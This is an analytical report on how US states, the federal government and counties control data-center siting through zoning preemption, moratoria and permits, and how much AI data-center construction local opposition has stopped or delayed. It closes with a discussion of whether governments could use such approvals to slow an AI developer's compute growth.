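In 2025 West Virginia passed House Bill 2014, the Power Generation and Consumption Act. It covers "high impact" data centers certified by the state's commerce secretary, and certified microgrid districts, which can run on their own power plants instead of the public grid. Under *West Virginia Code §5B-2-21B*, counties and cities can't apply zoning, noise, lighting or other land-use rules to a certified project. They also can't require a building permit, inspect the work or enforce the building code, so they can't issue stop-work orders. The owner must still follow the state building code and pay local taxes and service fees.

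Conservation West Virginia's *Governor, Legislature Yank Local Control of Data Centers from WV Residents* objects that data centers can now go "pretty much anywhere in the state". That is nearly true of zoning, but certification doesn't replace state environmental permits, so a large gas plant still needs an air permit.

The law has caused the most trouble in Tucker County, where the company Fundamental Data plans a data center with a 1,656-megawatt gas plant between two mountain towns. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, residents worry about how the project would affect an area that people visit for the outdoors. Tucker United, a residents' group, backed a bill to restore local oversight, but the bill stalled in January 2026. In February the House of Delegates voted down amendments on local control and water protection, then approved the state's certification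 rules (Coyne, 2026, *WV House passes new data center development rules without local control*).

Utah's Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) can take over land-use decisions, but it needs the local government's consent to include private land. MIDA supports the Stratos Project, a campus that the investor Kevin O'Leary wants to build near the Great Salt Lake. In May 2026 the three commissioners of Box Elder County approved the project in front of a booing crowd. Their agreement gave MIDA land-use authority over the area for 50 years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

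Lee Perry, one of the three commissioners, thought the county had no real choice because the land had never been zoned. In KUER's *Box Elder’s commissioners felt their hands were tied on the data center* (2026), he explained that the developer could have taken its plans straight to the county's building official, who would have had 21 days to decide and could have rejected them only on safety grounds. Perry said that by working with MIDA, the county got fire trucks, emergency services and more tax revenue.

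Utah lets local governments halt applications for up to 180 days, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Utah’s Emerging Framework for Responsible Data Center Development*. Box Elder County adopted such a moratorium in June, a month after approving Stratos, but exempted the project. Perry says the commissioners first heard of a firm deal at the end of March. If they had adopted the moratorium then, before the developer applied for a building permit, they might have had time to zone the land.

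They finally did so on December 2, 2026. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* reports that they also banned data centers in unincorporated areas, except those that need less than 10 megawatts and less than 10 acre-feet of water a year. The ban doesn't apply to Stratos, which may use 1,000 acre-feet. Perry and another commissioner had lost their primaries in June, partly because of the project.

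Residents are also fighting the transfer of power in court. The county rejected their petitions for a referendum, and their appeal was pending in mid-September. The outcome depends on whether the county's consent is "irrevocable" under state law and whether the commissioners' decisions were administrative, according to Banta (2026, *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters get a say*). In a separate lawsuit, the Alliance for Better Utah argues that the state constitution never allowed an unelected body to hold such powers (*Better Utah Takes Legal Action Against MIDA*). Even Utah's House speaker, Mike Schultz, now says that MIDA should not decide on new data centers, KSL reported in November (*A 'huge mistake'*).

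### States that protect local power

State legislatures often override counties on other kinds of land use. *State preemption laws are changing the land use landscape* (Kushner, 2026) reports that the National Association of Counties found more than 500 bills in 40 states with clauses that would do so. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that overriding local governments has worked for housing because state lawmakers tend to favor growth more than local ones do. It is less likely to help data centers, which have become unpopular with voters statewide.

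Recent state decisions have mostly preserved local authority over data centers. South Dakota passed a law in March 2026 that lets local governments continue to limit or prohibit them, and Florida preserved local siting authority in May. In Arizona, six Republicans joined Democrats to defeat a bill that would have required local governments to include data centers and small nuclear reactors in their land-use plans. Texas may be an exception. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers. State senator Paul Bettencourt then promised to challenge the ban (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*).

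Pennsylvania has increased local power without changing any zoning law. On August 18, 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro ordered state agencies to withhold permits from a data center until it has all its local approvals. If the developer accepts the state's conditions on energy costs, local hiring and the environment, the agencies will review its applications while the local process continues. If not, the state's environmental department won't begin its review until the local process is over, which could add a year or more to the schedule of a project with a large gas plant.

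The law firm McGuireWoods' survey *Data Center Legislation* (2026) says the order effectively gives local communities a veto. This is mostly right, but a developer can still challenge a total ban as exclusionary zoning. The order also took data centers already in the state's fast-track permit program out of it.

### Statewide pauses

Fifteen states considered moratorium bills in their 2025–26 sessions, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in a North Dakota Legislature memo. Maine would have been the first to enact one, but its governor vetoed the bill, LD 307. It would have barred state agencies and municipalities, including towns that wanted a large data center, from accepting or approving applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027 (w.media's *Maine’s Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development* (2026)).

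Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed LD 307, a moratorium on data centers, on April 24, 2026, because it had no exemption for a $550 million project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. She supported a moratorium in principle and would have signed the bill with the exemption, according to *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* (Office of Governor Janet Mills). The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, called the veto "simply wrong" in *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (Route Fifty, 2026). Five days later the House voted 72–65 for the bill, 20 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Mills then signed a law denying data centers certain state tax incentives and created a council to advise on policy.

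New York's pause, an executive order Governor Kathy Hochul signed on July 14, 2026, suspends only discretionary state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. It exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* notes that the order doesn't cover local permits. A project that needs no discretionary state permit can therefore still go ahead if the locality agrees.

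The governor's office described a pause of up to one year, but the order has no fixed end date. It lasts until the state finishes a general study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

New York's legislature had already passed a one-year moratorium on June 4, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). It would apply to state permits for data centers above 20 megawatts. The bill had still not reached Hochul in early December, and supporters rallied to urge her to sign it (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*). The lower threshold would make little difference to the leading AI developers, whose campuses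 are far larger than 50 megawatts. But a statute would be harder to undo than an order, which a governor can rescind.

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for data centers until the state's grid operator and utility regulator complete an audit. Developers can still get zoning and building permits. The pause may give them another reason to build their own gas plants.

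| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Approval affected | Local powers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia law, 2025 | In force | Local zoning and building permits for certified projects | Taxes and service fees |
| Utah's MIDA | In force, under challenge | Zoning inside project areas | Initial consent |
| Pennsylvania order, August 2026 | In force when last reported | State permits | All, and localities decide first |
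| Maine's LD 307 | Vetoed | State and municipal approvals from 20 megawatts | Would have kept only the power to refuse large sites |
| New York order, July 2026 | In force | Discretionary state environmental permits from 50 megawatts | All |
| Texas order, August 2026 | In force when last reported | Grid connections | All |
| Federal order, July 2025 | In force when last reported | Federal permits | All |

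### What the federal government has changed

President Donald Trump strongly supports data centers. He condemned New York's pause the day after it began (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). On August 31 he wrote that communities would reject data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". These statements have no legal effect on a county, and his administration's formal measures deal mainly with federal approvals.

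The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order of July 23, is the main federal measure. It can help a project only with federal permits. Project Jupiter, for example, would still have needed the county's zoning approval even if it had got its stormwater coverage from the EPA sooner.

Shorter federal environmental reviews also help only some projects. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of their major decisions, such as leasing land or granting a permit. A faster study can save a developer months if the project needs such a decision. But many data centers on private land get all their main permits from state and local bodies, so there may be no federal review to shorten.

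The EPA has also looked at what a developer may build before it has an air permit. Letting work begin earlier would help most where a data center has its own gas plant, because the developer could prepare the site while the agency studied the emissions. The developer would still need local zoning and building permits for that work, and couldn't run the turbines until it had the air permit. But the agency could find it harder to refuse that permit once the developer has spent heavily on the site.

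None of the congressional bills in McGuireWoods' September survey would override local zoning. Senator Tom Cotton has proposed reducing federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power, but counties would still control land use. The most far-reaching proposal, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, would stop construction. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez supports it in the House.

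Descriptions of the bill differ on when the halt would end. McGuireWoods says it would last until the government had studied environmental and economic effects, while S&P Global (2026) says it would last until Congress passed AI legislation that included government review of AI products before release. S&P Global also says the halt would cover upgrades to existing projects. Under either description, a county could still refuse a data center but couldn't authorize one to start. S&P Global suspects that the proposal is partly for show. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it.

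### Why a federal permit doesn't replace a zoning vote

A data center on private land needs every approval that applies to it. A federal wetlands permit means only that the project meets federal wetlands rules, so the county can still refuse to rezone the land. To change this, Congress would have to pass a law overriding local zoning, which it probably could do under its power over interstate commerce.

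Congress has limited local authority over other industries. Reason cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which restricts local zoning of cell towers. Local governments can still choose between sites, but they can't ban wireless service or refuse a tower over fears about radio waves if its emissions meet federal limits. Congress went further with interstate gas pipelines. Once federal regulators approve a route, the pipeline company can take the land it needs by eminent domain. Congress has passed no comparable law for data centers.

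An executive order directs federal agencies and can't cancel a county ordinance unless the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. A president who overrode zoning to help AI developers would face the same objection. Some supporters of data centers nevertheless think the president can act alone, including Overcash (2026), who argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that Trump already has the legal tools to override state moratoria.

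The closest thing to a federal override of local zoning is probably the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defense contracts ahead of other orders and allocate materials. A data center could get its transformers sooner under the act. But the act has no zoning provisions, so a court would have to read it very broadly to let a company build where the county forbids it.

xAI's claim that the military depends on Grok may still help it keep the Southaven turbines running. But a judge's reluctance to shut down equipment that is already running would not help a company that still needs a rezoning.

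### Building on federal land

Building on federal land is a more reliable way for a developer to avoid local zoning. The Constitution gives Congress power over federal property, and a city generally can't zone the federal government's own activities there. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Developers might also use military land. *San Diego cities push back on data centers* (Goldwasser, 2026) describes a local debate in which a data center at NAVWAR, a Navy site in San Diego, has come up.

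A private company that leases federal land must still follow some state rules. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987), which involved a company mining in a national forest, the Supreme Court assumed that federal law displaced the state's land-use planning there but held that the state could still require an environmental permit. The Clean Air Act requires even federal facilities to follow state and local air rules. A gas-powered campus on a military base would therefore need an air permit, usually from the state.

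The site would also need water and electricity, which often have to come from outside the federal boundary. A city could refuse to supply water, as Tucson did to Project Blue, although the developer might again use air cooling instead. Building on federal land therefore avoids the approval over which local officials have the most discretion, but leaves several others in place.

The federal government could also turn private land into federal land by buying it or taking it through eminent domain. It can take ownership quickly by filing a declaration in court and depositing the estimated compensation. Congress would still have to authorize the purpose and provide the money. This would be expensive and politically difficult for a single campus, but it is the most realistic way for the federal government to overrule a determined county without a new preemption law.

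### Countries where the national government decides

Some national governments have planning powers that the U.S. federal government lacks. In England, ministers can "call in" a planning application and decide it themselves instead of leaving it to the local council. The Dutch government has limited very large data centers nationally, and China's central government controls where data centers go and how much energy they use. Singapore, a city-state with no separate local governments to overrule, began a pause on new data centers in 2019.

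A national government with planning powers can force a project on an unwilling town or block one that a town wants. New York's order can only partly block projects, because it covers state permits in one state and developers can look elsewhere. Singapore's pause applied to the whole country, so developers could avoid it only by going abroad. Even a government with this power has to enforce its decisions, as Google's continued construction at Farciennes showed.

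### The case for and against override

The main argument for overriding local decisions is that data centers affect far more people than the residents of one county. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, has defended AI data centers as a national security obligation. The legislature's findings in *West Virginia Code §5B-2-21A* rely on effects that "transcend local borders", including economic growth, energy use and environmental concerns. If every county can refuse, a country may end up with fewer data centers than its people as a whole would choose.

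This is a good reason for a higher government to take part in the decision, but it doesn't show that the government should approve the project. New York's governor also considered statewide effects on the grid and the environment, and she paused permits. West Virginia's list includes environmental harm, which could justify stricter state review as easily as faster approval.

Opponents of override mainly object that residents bear the noise, traffic and pollution without having agreed to them. Local control also gives a county bargaining power. Box Elder's commissioners got money and emergency services even though they believed they had little power to refuse. Under West Virginia's law, a county has less to offer a certified project, so it is less likely to get concessions beyond the taxes and fees the law requires.

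Voters also need to know whom to hold responsible. In Box Elder, voters removed two commissioners over a project that state officials had discussed with O'Leary months before the county heard of a firm deal. Responsibility is clearer in West Virginia, where the state government has openly taken the decision away from counties. But Tucker County's residents are a small part of the state's electorate, so they have little chance of changing that decision by voting.

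A law modeled on the Telecommunications Act would be easier to defend than West Virginia's. It could forbid total bans and set deadlines for decisions while letting localities choose between sites and limit noise. It would also have to allow for a county's stronger claim to compensation for accepting a data center than for accepting a cell tower. A cell tower takes up little land and mostly serves people nearby, while a gigawatt campus can cover hundreds of acres and serve customers around the world.

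## How much construction has been stopped, delayed or moved

In the first nine months of 2026, developers canceled at least $260 billion of American data center projects after sustained local opposition, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Construction still reached a record, and most of the canceled projects were years from opening, so they would have added little capacity in 2026. The effect of the cancellations on capacity from about 2028 onward is harder to judge, because developers often propose more sites than they need and move to another when one fails.

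### The main counts

Data Center Watch, run by the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks data-center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It counted at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Its *Q1 2026* report counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for January to March. Its latest edition, released in September, counts 45 projects worth $68 billion for April to June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

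Heatmap Pro, the market intelligence service of the news site Heatmap, counts only cancellations, which its staff find by continuously surveying public officials, regulatory filings and local media. About half of the $260 billion came in July to September 2026. According to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), the service counted six canceled projects in 2024 and 25 in 2025, and the 25 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts.

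The climate company Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, has a narrower count. It found that opposition stopped 16 projects in July to September 2026, compared with seven a year earlier, as Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reported. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts their value at $64 billion. (The article by Johnson gives the total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a slip for billion.)

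Relae's method is the best documented. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) includes a project if the developer announced at least 100 megawatts or described the site as serving AI. Opposition must also have caused the outcome, which excludes projects that failed for lack of a grid connection. Relae searched local news, government records and existing trackers, including Data Center Watch, so the counts are not fully independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

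| Count | Period | Projects | Size | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch, from TechSpot | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Not stated | At least $260 billion | Canceled |
| Relae, from Johnson and McLaren | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |
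| Relae, from Gutierrez | January 2024–mid-May 2026 | 46 | $137–172 billion | Canceled, withdrawn or stalled |

For July to September, Heatmap Pro's figure of about $130 billion is twice Relae's. Relae's stricter criteria probably explain part of the gap. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, made an even more cautious count. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the institute had identified only four projects canceled that year and four more that were unlikely to proceed.

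### Why the totals are hard to interpret

A total for "blocked or delayed" projects counts a project delayed by two months the same as one that is never built, and it may consist mostly of delays. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects over two years and delayed another $46 billion, or 72% of the total.

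Projects can also recover after a tracker has listed them. The 46 cases in Gutierrez include Tucson's Project Blue, which is now under construction with a different cooling system. Moratoria, court orders or unresolved rezonings stalled another 14, and any of these projects could still be approved.

Many of the canceled projects might never have been built even without opposition. Announcing a data center costs little, and some developers do it before they have financing, equipment or a customer. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis give the example of Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus whose developer promised 300 megawatts in 2026. Satellite images showed no work on the site. The paper also examines requests for large grid connections in Texas, which had reached more than 410 gigawatts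 by April 2026, almost five times the state's record demand. It classifies 311 gigawatts of this as "phantom" demand from data centers that nobody was likely to build.

Serious developers add to the problem by pursuing several sites for the same capacity. If a company needs one campus, applies in three counties and is rejected in two, a tracker can record two blocked campuses even though the company has lost no capacity.

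The dollar values are also rough. Heatmap reports that only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so it considers its total an undercount. Relae's data lists Amazon's blocked campus in Warrenton, Virginia, at $39 million, which is the cost of the land alone. Fortune put the Saline Township campus at $16 billion, but its estimated cost later passed $43 billion. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would correspond to about 9 gigawatts. The true capacity could be much higher if many of the announced values leave out the chips.

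Counts of stopped, delayed or moved projects leave out some losses. Large technology companies drop many sites quietly, and a ban can deter developers from applying. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a growing number of governments that adopt restrictions before anyone has proposed a project. Heatmap Pro's total also omits some projects stalled by statewide pauses such as the one in Texas.

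Recorded cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025. Better detection may explain part of the increase, because organized groups publicize their victories and the number of active opposition groups is growing. It rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). But the increase in cancellations is probably too large to come from better detection alone.

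### How construction can rise while more projects fail

Suppose every campus has a capacity of one gigawatt and costs $30 billion. In the first year, developers want 10 campuses and propose 15 sites. In the second year, they want 14 campuses and propose 30 sites because they expect more opposition.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Campuses wanted | 10 | 14 |
| Sites proposed | 15 | 30 |
| Sites blocked | 2 | 10 |
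| Value of blocked sites | $60 billion | $300 billion |
| Sites left | 13 | 20 |
| Campuses built | 10 | 14 |

The value of blocked projects rises fivefold, while construction rises by 40%. In the second year, local governments would have to block 17 sites before developers ran short of them.

This assumes all the sites are equally good. If only 16 of the 30 have a realistic power supply, and four of those are among the 10 blocked, developers can build 12 campuses. The effect of local opposition depends heavily on whether it blocks sites with power or speculative ones.

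The figures for 2026 resemble those in the table. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported that the real estate firm CBRE found record construction in the first half of the year. Capacity in the main American markets reached 10.9 gigawatts, and Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest market for construction. In August, Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, described research from three other firms that found construction and investment still accelerating. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges the delays and cancellations but finds that they are only part of what is happening.

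The largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap. That is one year's spending by a few companies, while developers would have spread the $260 billion over several years, if they had spent it at all. The two sums therefore can't be used to calculate what share of the boom opposition has stopped.

SemiAnalysis forecasts data-center capacity by reviewing individual sites. In the six months to June 2026, as cancellations mounted, it changed its year-end forecast by about 1% for data centers that the largest North American cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for data centers that these companies and others lease. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that the loss from moratoria and local opposition has been "roughly nothing in delivered 2026 megawatts".

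The article's argument is convincing for 2026 but has little bearing on later years. By its own estimate, a developer can need more than four years to go from buying land to finishing a data center, so most sites refused in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later. The article also predates the pauses in New York and Texas and the November ballot measures. It dismisses many moratoria because they cover places where nobody planned to build, such as four Indiana counties without data centers, but the Texas pause on grid connections affects places where developers do plan to build.

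### Other causes of delay

Many data centers open late for reasons unrelated to permits. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 projects, totaling 16 gigawatts, that developers planned to complete that year. It expected 30–50% of them to be late, citing power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026). Up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although a typical project takes 12 to 18 months to build (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

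Sightline found that about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due in the United States in 2026 were under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reject this figure because their satellite images show that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, but its objection is reasonable because a list of public announcements will include many projects that were never going to open on time and miss some that developers build without publicity.

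Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites a similar estimate from the analytics firm Currence that perhaps half of the projects due in 2026 will be late because of electricity and local resistance. These estimates don't show how many months each cause adds. Gradient Flow's *12 GW announced. 5 GW under construction. What happens next?* emphasizes that a project with all its political approvals still needs power, transformers, chips, memory, cooling equipment and skilled workers.

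This table compares the main constraints. The waits for grid connections and electrical equipment come from Knuhtsen and colleagues, and the rezoning time is Rodgers Consulting's estimate for Maryland.

| Constraint | Typical wait | How developers get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas | On-site power, or buying land that already has a connection |
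| Efficient gas turbines | Into the early 2030s in some cases | Smaller turbines or fuel cells |
| Transformers and switchgear | Over a year for most; 3–5 years for one transformer part | Early orders, deposits and Chinese suppliers |
| Skilled labor | Varies | Higher wages, worker housing and prefabricated parts |
| Rezoning | 12–24 months | Another site, or land that already has the right zoning |

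Developers work on these constraints at the same time, so the slowest one determines the opening date. If a campus must wait three years for its transformers, a two-year rezoning may not delay it. Buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the queue, which favors companies with plenty of cash.

A company that loses a site can send its transformers and chips to another one, but it usually can't move the grid connection. A refusal is therefore most damaging when the site already has access to power, because a replacement site may wait several years for a connection.

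Two delayed projects show how hard it is to assign blame, and a tracker that lists only one cause for such projects will mislead its readers. At Vineland, New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised Nebius 100 megawatts by the end of 2025. Only about 25 were running by mid-December, mainly because of late deliveries and slow installation. Permit disputes have since added to the site's problems. At Denton, Texas, Core Scientific missed its target of 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. It had blamed permitting problems, weather and construction, and a redesign of Nvidia's chip systems also forced changes to the building.

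### What developers do after a refusal

Many developers withdraw before they are refused. In Gutierrez, developers withdrew in 20 of the 46 cases, while local bodies formally denied only seven. Withdrawing can let a developer reapply sooner. Google pulled its $1 billion project in Franklin Township, Indiana, minutes before the decisive council vote in September 2025, so it could reapply after three months instead of the year required after a denial. A withdrawal also avoids a public defeat that opponents elsewhere could cite.

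The developer may then try a friendlier county, submit a modified design, or choose unincorporated or former industrial land that needs fewer approvals. For example, the land developer Tract proposed a $14 billion campus near Buckeye, Arizona, in an unincorporated part of Maricopa County. Planners in Buckeye and neighboring Goodyear wrote formal letters against it. Neither city had a veto, but Tract withdrew all four applications in April 2024. In August it announced a larger campus on about 2,000 acres inside Buckeye, with $20 billion in expected investment. Relae's count still includes the original $14 billion.

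A refusal in one place can also leave room for a competitor nearby. San Marcos, Texas, denied the $1.5 billion Mayberry project partly because of concerns about the local aquifer. In April 2026 the county approved another project in the area, Cloudburst's, worth more than $10 billion.

Some developers keep the site but change the power plant. Project Jupiter in New Mexico tried to avoid the stricter federal air permit by splitting its gas generation into two plants. The applications requested nitrogen oxide limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons a year, just under the 250-ton threshold. In December 2025 the state's environment department found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. It later postponed its decision from April to July 2026 and ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments.

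The switch to fuel cells in April cut the estimated emissions to about 37 tons, but fuel cells still need gas. New Mexico's State Land Office had refused in March to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May the federal pipeline regulator, FERC, opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis then moved their estimate of first power to 2029. The public schedule had been late 2026, and in June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. If they are right, the project will be more than two years late, and the pipeline will have caused more of the delay than the air permit.

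| Project | Obstacle | Developer's response | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tract, Arizona | Two cities objected; applications withdrawn in April 2024 | Larger campus inside Buckeye | Four months until the new announcement |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Township refused rezoning in September 2025 | Lawsuit and settlement | Five weeks |
| Project Blue, Arizona | Tucson refused water in August 2025 | Air cooling and private wells | About a year, partly for other reasons |
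| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Air permit and pipeline route | Fuel cells | More than two years, by SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| Digital Gateway, Virginia | Court voided the rezonings in August 2025 | Project abandoned in July 2026 | Entire project |

These cases are not a representative sample, because projects that survive a refusal attract more follow-up coverage than those that disappear. They show that a refusal can delay a project by as little as a few weeks or end it. They also suggest that a refusal is most likely to stop a project when the developer can't easily replace what was refused. Developers could replace Tucson's water but not the Digital Gateway rezonings.

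A company can also lease capacity, as Anthropic and Google appear to do from xAI, but little finished space is available. Vincent reports a vacancy rate of 1.4% in the main American markets, or about 150 megawatts. A company that loses a gigawatt campus would therefore have to lease buildings that are still under construction or not yet started, and these need local approvals too.

Building abroad offers more room in principle. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models putting new data centers in the regions with the best energy resources and sending AI work there over the network. Doing this globally could relieve more than 95% of the capacity that faces connection delays and would cut carbon dioxide emissions from new capacity by 37.9%, but countries would have to coordinate their rules on data and computing. The study concerns energy shortages, and residents of the receiving regions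 might also object to data centers. It is hard to find a large American campus project that a developer has moved abroad after a local refusal.

Relocation may also change who lives near data centers. Gutierrez found that the typical household income within three miles of the 46 sites was about $82,000, slightly above the national median of $77,000. Only two sites were in areas with a high concentration of low-income residents, and only four were in areas with a high concentration of people of color. One explanation is that poorer communities have fewer resources to fight a project, so developers end up there. But the data cover only places where opposition succeeded. We cannot tell whether poorer places lose more often or receive fewer proposals without knowing where developers proposed and built other data centers.

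### Estimates of the effect on time and cost

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, has studied how long data centers take to develop. Many companies have tried to get power sooner through new technology and unusual deals with suppliers, but Helen Kou, who leads the firm's research on American power, told Latitude Media that delays such as those from local opposition were canceling out the time gained. This is some of the best available evidence that opposition affects schedules across the industry. But development times also depend on grid queues and equipment shortages, so an industry-wide trend doesn't isolate the effect of permits.

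About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled, according to Heatmap, and Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* found that 66% of the protested projects it tracked in that quarter were blocked or delayed. These rates may overstate the effect of opposition, because opponents may concentrate on projects that are already weak, some of which would have failed anyway. For similar reasons, Gutierrez explicitly makes no causal claims.

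A more reliable study would compare projects that narrowly won a local vote with those that narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. It would then follow the developers for several years and count what they built elsewhere. Such a study could not yet measure the full effect on capacity because the wave of refusals is too recent.

The cost of a known delay is easier to estimate. By Thomas's revenue figures, a three-month delay costs a one-gigawatt campus $2.5–3 billion, so a developer with customers waiting can justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a second site or a different cooling system.

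## Whether a government could use these approvals to hold back an AI developer

Suppose a government wants a leading AI company to stop growing, the company doesn't agree, and no law limits how much computing power an AI developer may use. The government could try to have every approval for the company's new data centers refused or delayed. It would have to hold the company's total computing power, including rented capacity, near its present level, so stopping one campus wouldn't be enough.

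Some developers might accept a slowdown that also applied to their rivals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of the most advanced AI. But a company with that view could still fight a freeze that applied only to itself.

### Why computing power is a point of control

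AI policy researchers have long seen computing power as the easiest ingredient of AI to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) is the standard early statement of this view. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical goods that a government can detect, count and keep from particular users. Only a few companies make the best chips.

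A data center is easier to detect than a shipment of chips. A gigawatt campus can cover hundreds of acres, draws as much power as a city and can't be moved. Its developer has to describe it in public applications before building, so officials can learn where a company plans to expand a year or more before the chips arrive.

Large sites matter most for training new models. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Relatively few large data centers hold most AI computing power.

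Developers also constantly need new sites. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. If its computing power grows at the same rate, three-quarters of the computing power it will use a year from now isn't running yet. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls growth in computing "the key to AI progress".

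Refusing to approve new sites also has a political advantage, because existing services keep running and customers don't lose anything they already have. For the same reason, Barnett recommends that a system of restraint let people keep using existing models.

But land and environmental approvals lack some of the features that make chips a good point of control. Officials measure a project in acres, megawatts and tons of pollution, which give only a rough idea of how much computation it will do. They also can't tell from a building plan whether the computers will train a new model or answer customers' questions. Thousands of American cities and counties can approve a data center, while a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Barnett's own plan doesn't rely on zoning. It would track chips, move them into monitored data centers and ban training above a set amount of computation.

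### What a refusal leaves running

Most approvals give a government much more control over expansion than over computers already in use. A finished data center that has its permits and follows the rules is very hard to close. xAI's Southaven turbines are easier to challenge because they never had air permits.

A developer can also add computing power to an approved building by replacing its chips. New chips usually do more computation per watt, and installing them normally needs no zoning vote. If a new generation does twice as much per watt, a site can double its computing power without using more electricity. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to control the chips.

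Refusals also take effect late. Most of the large sites due to open next year already have their main approvals, so withholding approvals from new projects today would mainly reduce a company's computing power in 2028 and later. To stop the company's computing power from growing before then, the government would have to withdraw approvals from projects under construction, where vested rights are strongest and the risk of having to pay damages is highest.

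An AI developer that is refused approval to build can rent data-center capacity instead. Sastry and colleagues found in 2024 that most major developers either belonged to the three largest American cloud companies or had computing partnerships with them. The permit applicant is therefore often a landlord or a cloud company, and the AI developer may sign a lease after the last public hearing. A county could refuse a data center meant for one developer and approve another whose owner later rents it to that same developer.

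Even a government with a lot of local influence would struggle to stop every site. Suppose a company has two gigawatts of data-center capacity and plans six more one-gigawatt campuses in six states, and the government has an 80% chance of stopping each, independently of the others. Its chance of stopping all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. On average, the company would still build 1.2 gigawatts, increasing its capacity by 60%.

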